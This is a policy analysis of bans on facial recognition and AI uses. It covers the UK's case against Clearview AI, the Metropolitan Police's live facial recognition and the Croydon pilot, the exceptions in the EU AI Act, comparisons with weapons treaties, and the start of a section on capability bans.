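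Britain's case against Clearview has stalled at an earlier stage. The Information Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

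British law applies to a foreign company if its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview says that its technology does not monitor behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The judges must also decide whether monitoring by Clearview's customers is enough for the law to apply, and whether work for foreign police is exempt. The charity Privacy International, which supports the Information Commissioner, replies that a private supplier cannot claim the legal protection that states have.

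More than four years after the fine, the courts were still considering whether the regulator could impose it. The AI Act now also bans the untargeted scraping of faces for databases and sets a higher maximum fine, but that does not make a fine easier to collect from a company in New York.

Americans had better results against Clearview because its business and assets were within reach of US courts. An Illinois law lets people sue businesses that take their biometric data without consent. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people affected 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

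European authorities can penalize Clearview AI's customers, as Sweden did when it fined its own police for using the company's software. They may also be able to hold its managers liable. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether directors were personally liable, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in 2025. Unlike a fine on the company, a criminal case could make it risky for executives to travel to Europe.

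### Flat bans and questions of fact

Supporters of categorical bans argue that such bans are easier to enforce than rules that require case-by-case judgment. EDRi wrote in 2024 that any European police force trying to use live identification would be "automatically in contravention" of the Act. This is nearly true in a country without an authorising law, where a complainant about the cameras at the railway station would only have to prove that police were matching travellers' faces live.

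Once the country allows all three exceptions, the same complaint raises many more questions. Was the man on the watchlist suspected of drug trafficking, which is on the list of offences, or of burglary, which is not? Did police have a reason to expect him at this station? Did the search last longer than it had to, and was the case too urgent to ask a judge first? The answers are in the investigation file, which police can often refuse to disclose while they are looking for the man.

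Exceptions also make a breach harder for observers to recognize. In a city with a total ban, a phone showing live face alerts is evidence of a breach. If the law permits some searches, an officer can say that this one was permitted, and a bystander cannot check. Limits on a ban's scope have the same effect, as in the Hungarian dispute, which depended entirely on how soon police sent the pictures.

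This argument is good on proving a breach but weaker on detecting one. San Francisco has one of the strictest bans in the country, yet its police made at least five forbidden requests before a newspaper found them. Exceptions can make detection easier, because a lawful search produces a request, a decision and a notification that a supervisor can later compare with the system's logs, whereas a force under a total ban has no lawful searches to record. A council that wants its ban to work therefore needs another source of evidence. The most useful may be the neighbouring force's records, if state law requires that force to record who asked for each search.

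## Britain, where police never faced a ban

No British law forbids police to use live facial recognition to identify passers-by, and none expressly allows it. Data protection law, human rights law and each force's own policy set the limits. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, began testing the technology in 2016 and put it into regular use in January 2020. Britain gives some idea of how police use the technology without a ban.

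### What the courts required

Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police for scanning his face in public. His lawyers argued that live identification was lawful only with certain safeguards, but the courts required none of them. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a later judgment, lists these safeguards. Police would need grounds to think that the people they sought were likely to be at the place. They could use cameras only at sites such as airports or big events, could look only for serious criminals, and would have to specify where the watchlist pictures came from.

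Bridges still won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category was "other persons where intelligence is required". The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex.

But the court did not think the scan itself was disproportionate. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that scanning many other people too did not give that effect more weight. Campaigners fundamentally disagree, because their objection to mass surveillance is about the number of people scanned. If a court considers each passer-by separately, searching a million faces is no harder to justify than searching a hundred.

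The judgment required police to write clearer rules but didn't specify how strict the rules had to be. The Metropolitan Police adopted its present policy in September 2024. The next major case arose from an earlier mistake. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, because the system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted the match but made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement.

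Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy contains the clear limits that were missing in Bridges. Police may use live identification in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

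The hotspot rule is clear but broad. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon is a crime hotspot if it ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. About a quarter of every district therefore qualifies on crime rate alone, however safe the district is, and would still qualify if crime halved everywhere. Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

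The claimants offered a mathematical analysis of how much of London the rules open to the cameras. The court refused to admit it because the legal question was whether the rules prevented arbitrary decisions, not how much ground they covered. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not ask whether the policy was proportionate, and the judges declined to consider permanent cameras. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants planned to appeal.

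### From a few vans to fixed cameras

Use grew quickly under these rules. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates counted 63 deployments of camera vans in police records for 2023 and at least 256 for 2024. Police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. In London, the cameras scanned over three million faces in 2025, and by April 2026 the Metropolitan Police had made more than 2,100 arrests with them. The face totals include repeat scans of the same person, so a commuter who passes the same camera ten times adds ten.

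The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) mentions £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available in England and Wales. The Metropolitan Police is also adding fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists press reports that the Oxford Street cameras would start in December 2026. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

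### What the Croydon pilot achieved

The fixed cameras follow a pilot in Croydon, south London, that ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, monitored them remotely and kept officers nearby to stop people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In 24 operations, the cameras scanned more than 470,000 passers-by and police made 173 arrests. The force reported one false alert.

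That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The British Transport Police found nobody with their scans at London railway stations, so results depend heavily on the place and the watchlist. Police chose Croydon for its high crime and because they had used the cameras there before, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

The Home Office says the 173 included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, but it gives no number for each offence. About a fifth of the arrests, 37, were for breaches of conditions set by a court (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). One man, for example, was wanted for allegedly breaking his conditions as a registered sex offender (Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*).

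Arrests also do not always lead to convictions. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that live identification had led to 249 arrests in the borough since the start of 2024, and that 193 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned. In the remaining cases, the cameras may have found the right person and the case may have been weak or still open, so the news site goes too far in concluding that the cameras had not identified a criminal.

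Nobody knows how many of the 173 people the police would have caught without the cameras. Three-quarters of those arrested in the first half of the pilot lived in Croydon, so officers could have looked for many of them at home. But that takes time, and a suspect who is free for another six months may hurt somebody. The cameras probably help most with people who break court conditions, since police may not learn of a breach unless they happen to meet the person. A fair test would compare how quickly police find similar suspects with and without the cameras.

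The claim about crime is weaker. The force reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, and 21% fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls. But one arrest every 35 minutes implies only about 100 hours of scanning, or roughly 2% of the six months. Deterrence and the arrest of a few prolific offenders could reduce crime outside those hours. However, crime often falls back on its own in an area chosen because its crime was high, and the announcement gives no figures for a similar area without cameras.

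The false alert rate also excludes stops of people whom the system identifies correctly but who have done nothing wrong that day. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches. The other 79 stops count as successes for the software, and many Londoners would want police to make them, but the people stopped gave officers no reason for an arrest.

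### Accuracy by ethnic group

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live system used in London and South Wales in 2023. At the usual threshold, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist and, with a watchlist of 10,000, wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no significant differences between ethnic groups at that threshold. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than others, so the finding holds only while police keep the threshold high.

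London police report a far lower false alert rate than the laboratory found. A stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist could explain the difference, but police cannot count the wanted people whom a stricter threshold misses. The laboratory test is also a poor guide to cases like Thompson's, because brothers look more alike than strangers do.

The laboratory found a much larger gap in software for retrospective identification. At a low threshold, the German company Cognitec's program returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government published the bias reports in December 2025 among a large set of documents. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* criticises this as poor communication. The Home Office says police can start using a replacement without bias in 2027.

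### Immigration enforcement

In October 2026 the Home Office published rules for its own immigration officers. They allow live identification for administrative breaches of immigration law as well as for crimes, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Officers must justify each use, restrict the watchlist and decide themselves whether to act. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that the rules also set accuracy thresholds.

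Officials have already run a trial of facial recognition at the ferry port of Holyhead (Harkness, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, 2026). They are now considering it for transport hubs and public events (IBTimes UK, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, 2026).

Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said using the technology on people not suspected of a crime was different in kind. The3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, pointed out that immigration records have contained errors, so a watchlist built from them could lead officers to stop someone who is in the country lawfully, even if the system identifies that person correctly.

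The expansion needed no vote in Parliament. An EU ban might not have prevented it, though, because Article 5 covers only law enforcement, and searching for someone who has merely overstayed a visa may not count as law enforcement. In that case, data protection law would determine whether the search was legal.

### The law the government now plans

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law for England and Wales, having consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports support for such a law, though not agreement on its content. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) counts 1,261 online replies and 588 by email, which the Home Office did not treat as representative.

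The rules would be part of the Police Reform Bill. A new watchdog would check compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a statutory code would set standards for every force. Businesses would get a separate code.

Live identification would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The rule's effect depends on how "could" is read. Somebody wanted by the courts could be in a busy shopping street on any afternoon, so a loose reading would permit most of what police do now, while requiring intelligence about a particular person would end routine hotspot scanning. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave a clearer case in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial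 recognition camera laws*, saying she would not expect police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had also seen forces follow different practices when he watched deployments.

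Civil liberties groups object to the timing as much as to the content. Liberty welcomed the commitment to a law but said safeguards should have come before the cameras. Big Brother Watch urged the Metropolitan Police to stop until Parliament had legislated. In August, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its roll-out, arguing that the cameras treat everyone as a suspect (Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes furthest, proposing to prohibit the technology in most cases, with very specific exceptions. That would bring Britain close to the EU's position.

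### Does a ban with exceptions restrain police more?

| | Metropolitan Police | EU countries that use the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The force's own policy, under general law | A national authorising law |
| Offences | In hotspots, also theft, fraud, drugs, property damage and immigration offences | 16 listed offences with a maximum of at least four years |
| Who approves | A police officer | A court or independent authority |
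| Whom police look for | Everyone on a watchlist drawn up for the deployment | A specific person, on the Commission's reading |
| Known volume | Over three million faces in 2025 | No overall figure |

As written, the EU ban is much stricter than the British rules. Article 5 requires roughly the same thing as two of the safeguards that Bridges sought without success: a reason to expect the wanted person at the place, and a limit to serious crime. On the Commission's reading, the Croydon operations would have been illegal in every country bound by the ban, because police scanned for a general watchlist. Even with a separate permission for each suspect, police could not have used live identification to look for people whose only offence was a breach of court conditions. Italian and German police give up arrests of this kind, which is a real drawback of the ban.

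Practice also seems to differ. Few EU countries have authorised live identification, while British police forces needed no new law to move from occasional vans to fixed cameras. A ban with exceptions therefore very probably restrains live identification more than general law and police policy do. The difference comes mostly from requiring a national law and outside approval of each search, and less from the list of offences.

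However, British police are more open about their use. The Metropolitan Police normally announces deployments in advance, puts up signs and publishes its false alerts, while the EU's register of police systems is closed to the public. Some of the apparent difference in volume may therefore be due to differences in reporting.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the ban. British police had years of practice before the AI Act existed, while the Italian data protection authority rejected a live system in 2021 under older law. Even without the ban, many European forces might have scanned few people. Denmark, where the ban does not bind police, would make a better comparison than Britain if its police published comparable figures. And the ban limits only live searches, so it does not affect the many face searches that French police run in their criminal records file.

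## Why exceptions spread and why some bans hold

Many bans on face recognition had exceptions from the start or acquired them within a few years. Yet most American city bans survive, and few EU governments have let their police use live identification. Older legal theories about how rules gain exceptions explain part of this pattern, and political incentives explain more of it. International weapons bans offer a way to test these explanations outside AI.

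### Exceptions and narrower rules

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) that an exception is part of the rule it limits. Drafters can usually write the same limit with or without an exception. A law could ban live identification "except to find missing people" or "of anyone who is not missing". Both versions allow police to do the same things. Adding an exception is therefore just one way of changing the rule.

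If Schauer is right, the number of exceptions is a poor measure of a ban's strength. The ban on manipulative AI in the Commission's 2021 draft had no exceptions, but it covered very little because the Commission defined manipulation so narrowly.

Schauer accepted that a rule can have many exceptions, but thought it stops being a rule if officials can add more whenever the circumstances seem to justify them. According to Finkelstein's *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (2000), Schauer would let a judge depart from a rule's text only if following it led to an absurd result. By Schauer's test for what counts as a rule, the AI Act's closed list of 16 offences qualifies, while a clause that let police scan crowds for anyone they considered dangerous hardly would.

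Finkelstein thinks that no real exceptions exist under Schauer's definition. She gives the example of a door marked "authorised personnel only". The permission for staff is part of the rule, but a doctor who runs in to treat a heart attack relies on something outside it. In criminal law, this difference can decide who has to prove what. It also matters for face recognition, because police who use an exception in the AI Act must justify the search to a judge, while a shop outside the ban's scope does not have to. Schauer is right about what a ban permits, but the distinction Finkelstein draws affects who has to justify their actions.

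### The cost of writing and applying a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply because both judges and the people bound by them have to interpret them. People are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

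Whether a rule or a standard takes less work overall depends on how often the question comes up. If a rule takes *D* more hours to draft than a standard and saves *k* hours on each later decision, it saves time overall after *D*/*k* decisions. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 extra hours to draft and saves five hours per decision breaks even after 200 decisions.

A flat ban on face recognition is easy to write and follow, but it forbids some searches that almost everyone would allow. Legislators can list those searches one by one, as the EU did with its offences, or leave them to a judge by writing that a search must be "proportionate". The second way is quicker to agree on, which is one reason why vague conditions are common in negotiated bans. Judges and police then have to work out how to apply those conditions.

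Kaplow's reasoning suggests that police most need detailed rules for the searches they run most often. But in France, the many face searches in the criminal records file rest largely on a short passage in a decree.

### When one step makes the next cheaper

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision that someone finds attractive makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that this person opposes. A slippery slope can exist even when the two decisions are dissimilar and it is easy to draw a line between them, because the later decision depends on where other voters will draw the line.

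Volokh anticipated the dispute over face recognition in one of his examples. Suppose 20% of voters want no police cameras in the street, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, three in ten voters think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would fail with 42% of the vote, while one for cameras without it would pass with 56%.

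A few years later the cameras are in place, and adding face recognition costs almost nothing. All of the 60% who like the idea now vote for it. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition have helped bring about the outcome they most opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

Whether allowing cameras leads to face recognition depends on the mix of voters. Suppose 30% wanted no cameras, 40% wanted cameras without face recognition and 30% wanted cameras with it. If cost played no part, the middle group could vote for the cameras and later join the opponents of cameras to block the software. Volokh argues that cost can break up the coalition against the software.

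The AI Act allows this because it restricts neither the sale of live face recognition nor the installation of the cameras. Exceptions can also make wider use cheaper later. If the law changed, a police force that had already bought the software and trained its officers to look for abducted children could look for burglars at little extra cost.

Laws can also affect opinions. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of the same article republished on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how people infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. They may then accept other proposals with the same justification. A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Another post on the blog, *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, gives the example of handguns. Once small, cheap ones are banned, banning all handguns becomes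 the middle option between the existing law and banning every firearm. Similarly, searching for burglars may look moderate once police can search for murderers.

Face recognition laws have followed this pattern only in part. Three years after New Orleans allowed searches of recordings for violent crimes, two council members proposed allowing live identification for a longer list of crimes, but the proposal failed. The first exception may have made a second more likely, but it did not guarantee one. Vermont's exception for child sexual exploitation does not seem to have led to others, and the EU's list of offences shrank during negotiations.

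### New tasks for old systems

A system can take on new tasks even if nobody amends the law. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a system's proper task that is hard to notice but transforms what the system does, and is therefore open to dispute. Each change seems to extend what the system already does, until the system does something different in kind. Koops notes that the term is a criticism, and thinks it is a useful way to call for debate about whether the new activity is proper.

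Use of the French criminal records file, for example, spread from investigations to street identity checks without Parliament's approval. Each check probably seemed minor to the officer who made it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, criticises Koops's definition for making function creep look like a departure from normal operation. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems, so people should expect creep. This disagreement affects how to design a ban, because a supervisor who watches for creep may be enough if creep is unusual. If it is normal, legislators who want to prevent a use may also have to restrict the database or the software, and give up legitimate uses too.

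### Victims, organised users and everyone else

Exceptions also have a political advantage. An exception for missing children helps a child whom voters can picture, and the police who would use it have press officers and regular access to ministers. Everyone who walks past a camera loses something, but so little that few will write to a legislator about it. If politicians respond mainly to people who notice a decision and care about it, they will approve the exception even when its total harm exceeds its benefit.

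Much of the record fits this account. Members of the European People's Party accused opponents of putting ideology before children's safety, and governments negotiated on behalf of their own police. In Virginia, Clearview AI hired six lobbyists when the state rewrote its ban. But the public can be represented by organised groups too, as it was by the American Civil Liberties Union and European Digital Rights. Supporters of bans can also point to identified victims, such as the people police arrested after a false match.

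The German survey by Kieslich and Lünich helps explain why the wider public has had little influence on the details. They ran it online from 19 June to 7 July 2023, beginning five days after the European Parliament voted for a total ban. Each respondent read about police using remote biometric identification in one of four ways, either live or on recordings, and either to find serious criminals or to protect large events. Respondents then rated three proposals on a five-point scale: a ban, compulsory tests by independent companies before police use a system, and compulsory entry in a public register.

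Neither the timing nor the purpose of the search significantly affected support for any of the three. For the ban, the estimated gap in support between live and retrospective use was 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.20), so a large difference is unlikely, at least among people like these respondents.

Attitudes to discrimination and to the police mattered much more. The table gives standardised effects, so a value of 0.41 means that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure supported the proposal 0.41 standard deviations more strongly.

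| Attitude | Ban | Independent tests | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the technology discriminates (direct effect) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Trust in police (total effect) | −0.25 | −0.02, not significant | −0.06, not significant |
| Trust in AI (total effect) | −0.18 | −0.04, not significant | −0.02, not significant |

These are correlations, so they do not prove that losing trust in the police makes people want a ban. People who already dislike the technology may also be quicker to call it discriminatory. Kieslich and Lünich do not report average support for the proposals, so readers cannot tell whether most respondents wanted a ban. Each respondent saw only one scenario, and some might have distinguished between a live search and a search of recordings if asked to compare them.

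The results still suggest that bans are politically vulnerable. If support for a ban depends on distrust, a popular police chief can erode it, while support for tests and registers may be steadier. Legislators who drop recordings from a ban may also lose few voters, because voters do not seem to follow the distinction closely. Kieslich and Lünich cite other surveys in which AI ethics was not on most Germans' agenda. They warn that without a broad public debate, organised groups could dominate the decisions, with police citing child protection and terrorism.

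### The case for exceptions

Defenders of exceptions argue that a short rule always forbids too much. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a famous dispute about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would forbid a memorial made from a working military truck. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule applied without knowing its purpose. San Francisco faced a similar problem when its ban turned out to cover city employees' iPhones.

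More careful drafting cannot remove the problem. *The Gap* (Alexander 1991) argues that there may always be a gap between what people have most reason to do and what legislators have most reason to require. A legislator may sensibly forbid all live identification because police would stretch any exception, but an officer looking for an abducted child has excellent reasons to use it. An exception narrows the gap in cases legislators can foresee. Supporters of a flat ban have to accept that it will sometimes forbid justified uses.

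Exceptions also help bans win enough votes to pass. The European Parliament's total ban on live identification could not become law because the EU's governments would not accept it. The ban that passed has exceptions, but it requires a new national law and outside approval before police can use live identification.

Volokh describes the opposite failure, in which people reject a modest measure they like because they fear what will follow. He suggests that a firm limit on later steps can make the modest measure acceptable. His main example of such a limit is a constitutional right. A right to own guns, for instance, lets gun owners accept registration without fearing confiscation. The AI Act's rule that governments may not add offences to the list works similarly, because it lets someone accept searches for murderers without trusting every future interior minister not to expand the list.

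An exception may protect a ban from repeal. When a ban stops police from looking for a serial rapist, opponents can use the case to campaign against the whole ban. They have weaker examples if the ban makes an exception for such cases. Bans in New Orleans and Virginia left local police with no ready way to run a search for a violent criminal, and both were loosened within two years.

The evidence for this last argument is weak, though, because the bans in San Francisco, Boston and many other cities also lack such an exception and have survived. An exception may matter most where support for the ban is shallow, as it seems to have been among Virginia's legislators.

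### Chemical weapons and an exception for police

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has broad exceptions and is still among the most successful arms control treaties. Its 193 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. The treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Without that clause, the treaty would forbid the chlorine that cities use to disinfect drinking water.

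The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement, including riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Negotiators left unclear how far this exception extends. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where armed men held hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the drug. The exception arguably covered this use because it was part of a police operation inside Russia.

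In December 2021 the members decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. Members can therefore narrow an exception after adopting a treaty, but in this case it took them 19 years. The exception also keeps tear gas in production, and soldiers can carry it to the front. In 2024 the organisation that oversees the treaty confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained tear gas.

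This case counts against the idea that exceptions inevitably undo a ban. But the treaty has advantages that face recognition bans lack. Its members declare their chemical plants, which international inspectors visit. It is also usually easier to tell war from domestic policing than to tell a live face search from one run an hour later.

### Landmines and the right to leave

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they may not attach reservations when they join. They may keep a small number of mines to train people in mine clearance. During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other negotiators refused, and the United States never joined.

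The Mine Ban Treaty has no exception for a country that fears invasion, but it allows members to leave on six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the treaty and had used mines widely in Ukraine. The five governments argued that they could no longer give up a weapon that would slow an attack.

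An exception for threatened countries would have allowed the use that the governments that left wanted back. They would have remained members only in name, and others could have claimed the same exception. Defenders of exceptions can say that the treaty was too rigid to survive a change in threat. But the withdrawals kept the rule intact for the roughly 160 remaining members, although it no longer protects the populations of the countries that left.

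The Mine Ban Treaty also limits the right to leave, since a member at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text doesn't provide for suspension. Leaving is easier in peacetime, so the treaty depends heavily on whether governments still feel safe. Similarly, in EU countries without an authorising law, an attack could persuade a national majority to let police use the cameras. The change might not come immediately, as the five countries voted to leave the treaty about three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

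### Blinding lasers and early timing

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had deployed them widely. China had already offered a portable one for sale, and the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system that same month. The ban, a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons, forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

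The ban probably held partly because it came early, when few officers had trained with the weapon and few companies depended on selling it. In Volokh's camera example, by contrast, the equipment has already been paid for, which makes wider use cheaper. Police departments in several American cities were likewise already using face recognition when their councils banned it.

The protocol is also narrow. It covers only permanent blindness in people who aren't looking through optical equipment such as binoculars, and it excludes blindness that a lawful laser causes incidentally. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, measure distances or guide bombs. They gave up little by accepting the ban, so it may have survived as much because of low demand as because of timing. Separating the two causes would require a comparable ban on a weapon that generals badly wanted, and none is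 available.

### A ban that grew in 2026

Bans can also expand. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's safeguards for searches of recordings, but it added two prohibitions to the article that bans live identification. The EU adopted the law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

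Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text of the ban, which contains two prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person's consent is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material and has no consent exception. The maximum fine for a company is the same as for the Act's other bans.

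The new bans cover sale as well as use, while the ban on live identification covers only use. Under the deal that negotiators made in May, companies may not sell a system made for this purpose, or any system that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

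"Reasonable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so regulators and courts will have to decide later how much protection is enough. They could weaken the ban without any new exception by accepting a filter that users easily get around.

The political explanation fits the EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps well. The victims are identifiable, and many are women and children whose pictures classmates or strangers have misused. No ministry needs the software. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Omnibus, pushed for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Legislators used the same law to delay safeguards for people whose faces police search for in recordings. Those people are much harder to identify, and the police are an organised user.

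### Design features and outcomes

The table compares nine bans by features that legislators can choose or at least anticipate. "Further law" means that another law must be passed before anyone can use an exception. The penalties are those in the ban or, where the table says so, in the law that replaced it.

| Ban | Exempt user | Expiry date | Further law | Substitute | Detecting a breach | Penalty | Outcome |
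|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: live identification | Security services; police for three purposes | None | Yes | Searching recordings | Hard | Fines, but each country decides for public bodies | In force; few countries authorise police use |
| San Francisco | Federal agencies | None | No | Searches by other forces | Hard | Court order | In force; amended for phones |
| New Orleans | State and federal agencies | None | No | Private live alerts | Hard | Reports to the council since 2022 | Partly repealed |
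| Virginia, 2021 | State police | None | Yes | State police searches | Hard | Misuse a crime under the 2022 law | Replaced in 2022; probably back in 2026 |
| California | Police using pictures from other cameras | January 2023 | No | Pictures from fixed cameras | Hard | Court order | Expired |
| Chemical weapons | Police | None | No | Conventional weapons | Inspections | Sanctions by other members | Nearly universal, with some violations |
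| Landmines | Trainers in mine clearance | None, but members may leave | No | Mines against vehicles | Fairly easy once people find mines | National criminal law | Five members left |
| Blinding lasers | None | None | No | Dazzling lasers | Injuries are visible | None in the protocol | No known large-scale use |
| AI Act: intimate images | Security services | None | No | Software from outside the EU | Easy to see, hard to trace | Fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Took effect in December 2026 |

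Nine cases are too few to isolate the effect of any feature, and they are not independent. American cities copied one another's wording, and many acted in the months after George Floyd's killing. The two AI Act bans share a legislature and a system of fines. The landmine treaty came about partly because governments failed to agree on a mine ban at the review conference that adopted the laser protocol. The five withdrawals from that treaty are closer to one event than to five, because neighbouring governments coordinated their response to the same threat.

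The legal default, meaning the rule that applies if legislators do nothing, seems to matter more than the number of exceptions. California's ban expired because legislators did not act. Inaction has kept live identification illegal in most of the EU, and it probably restored Virginia's ban on use by local police when the permission expired. A legislature that wants a restriction to last can therefore put the time limit on the permission rather than the ban, so that opponents need a new majority to extend the permission.

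Penalties explain less about why bans hold. The laser protocol has none and has held, while Virginia made misuse a crime and still found that some departments had left searches out of their reports. Nearly every banned use in the table has a substitute, even where the ban lasted. A substitute makes a ban easier to avoid, which may help the ban survive by relieving the pressure for repeal. San Francisco's detectives, for example, had less reason to fight the ban openly if a neighbouring force would run the search. But the substitute also means that the ban does less to protect the person in the picture.

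## Bans on dangerous AI capabilities

Most bans on face recognition restrict how people use existing software. Since 2025, campaigners and some legislators have also asked for laws against building certain AI systems at all. Their main target is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Such capability bans are harder to write and enforce than use bans.

Drafters have to define a dangerous capability before it exists. European officials could watch police scan a crowd and describe what they saw, but nobody can yet inspect a superintelligent system. Drafters can list the abilities such a system would probably have, but these are hard to measure. They can instead use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to the danger.

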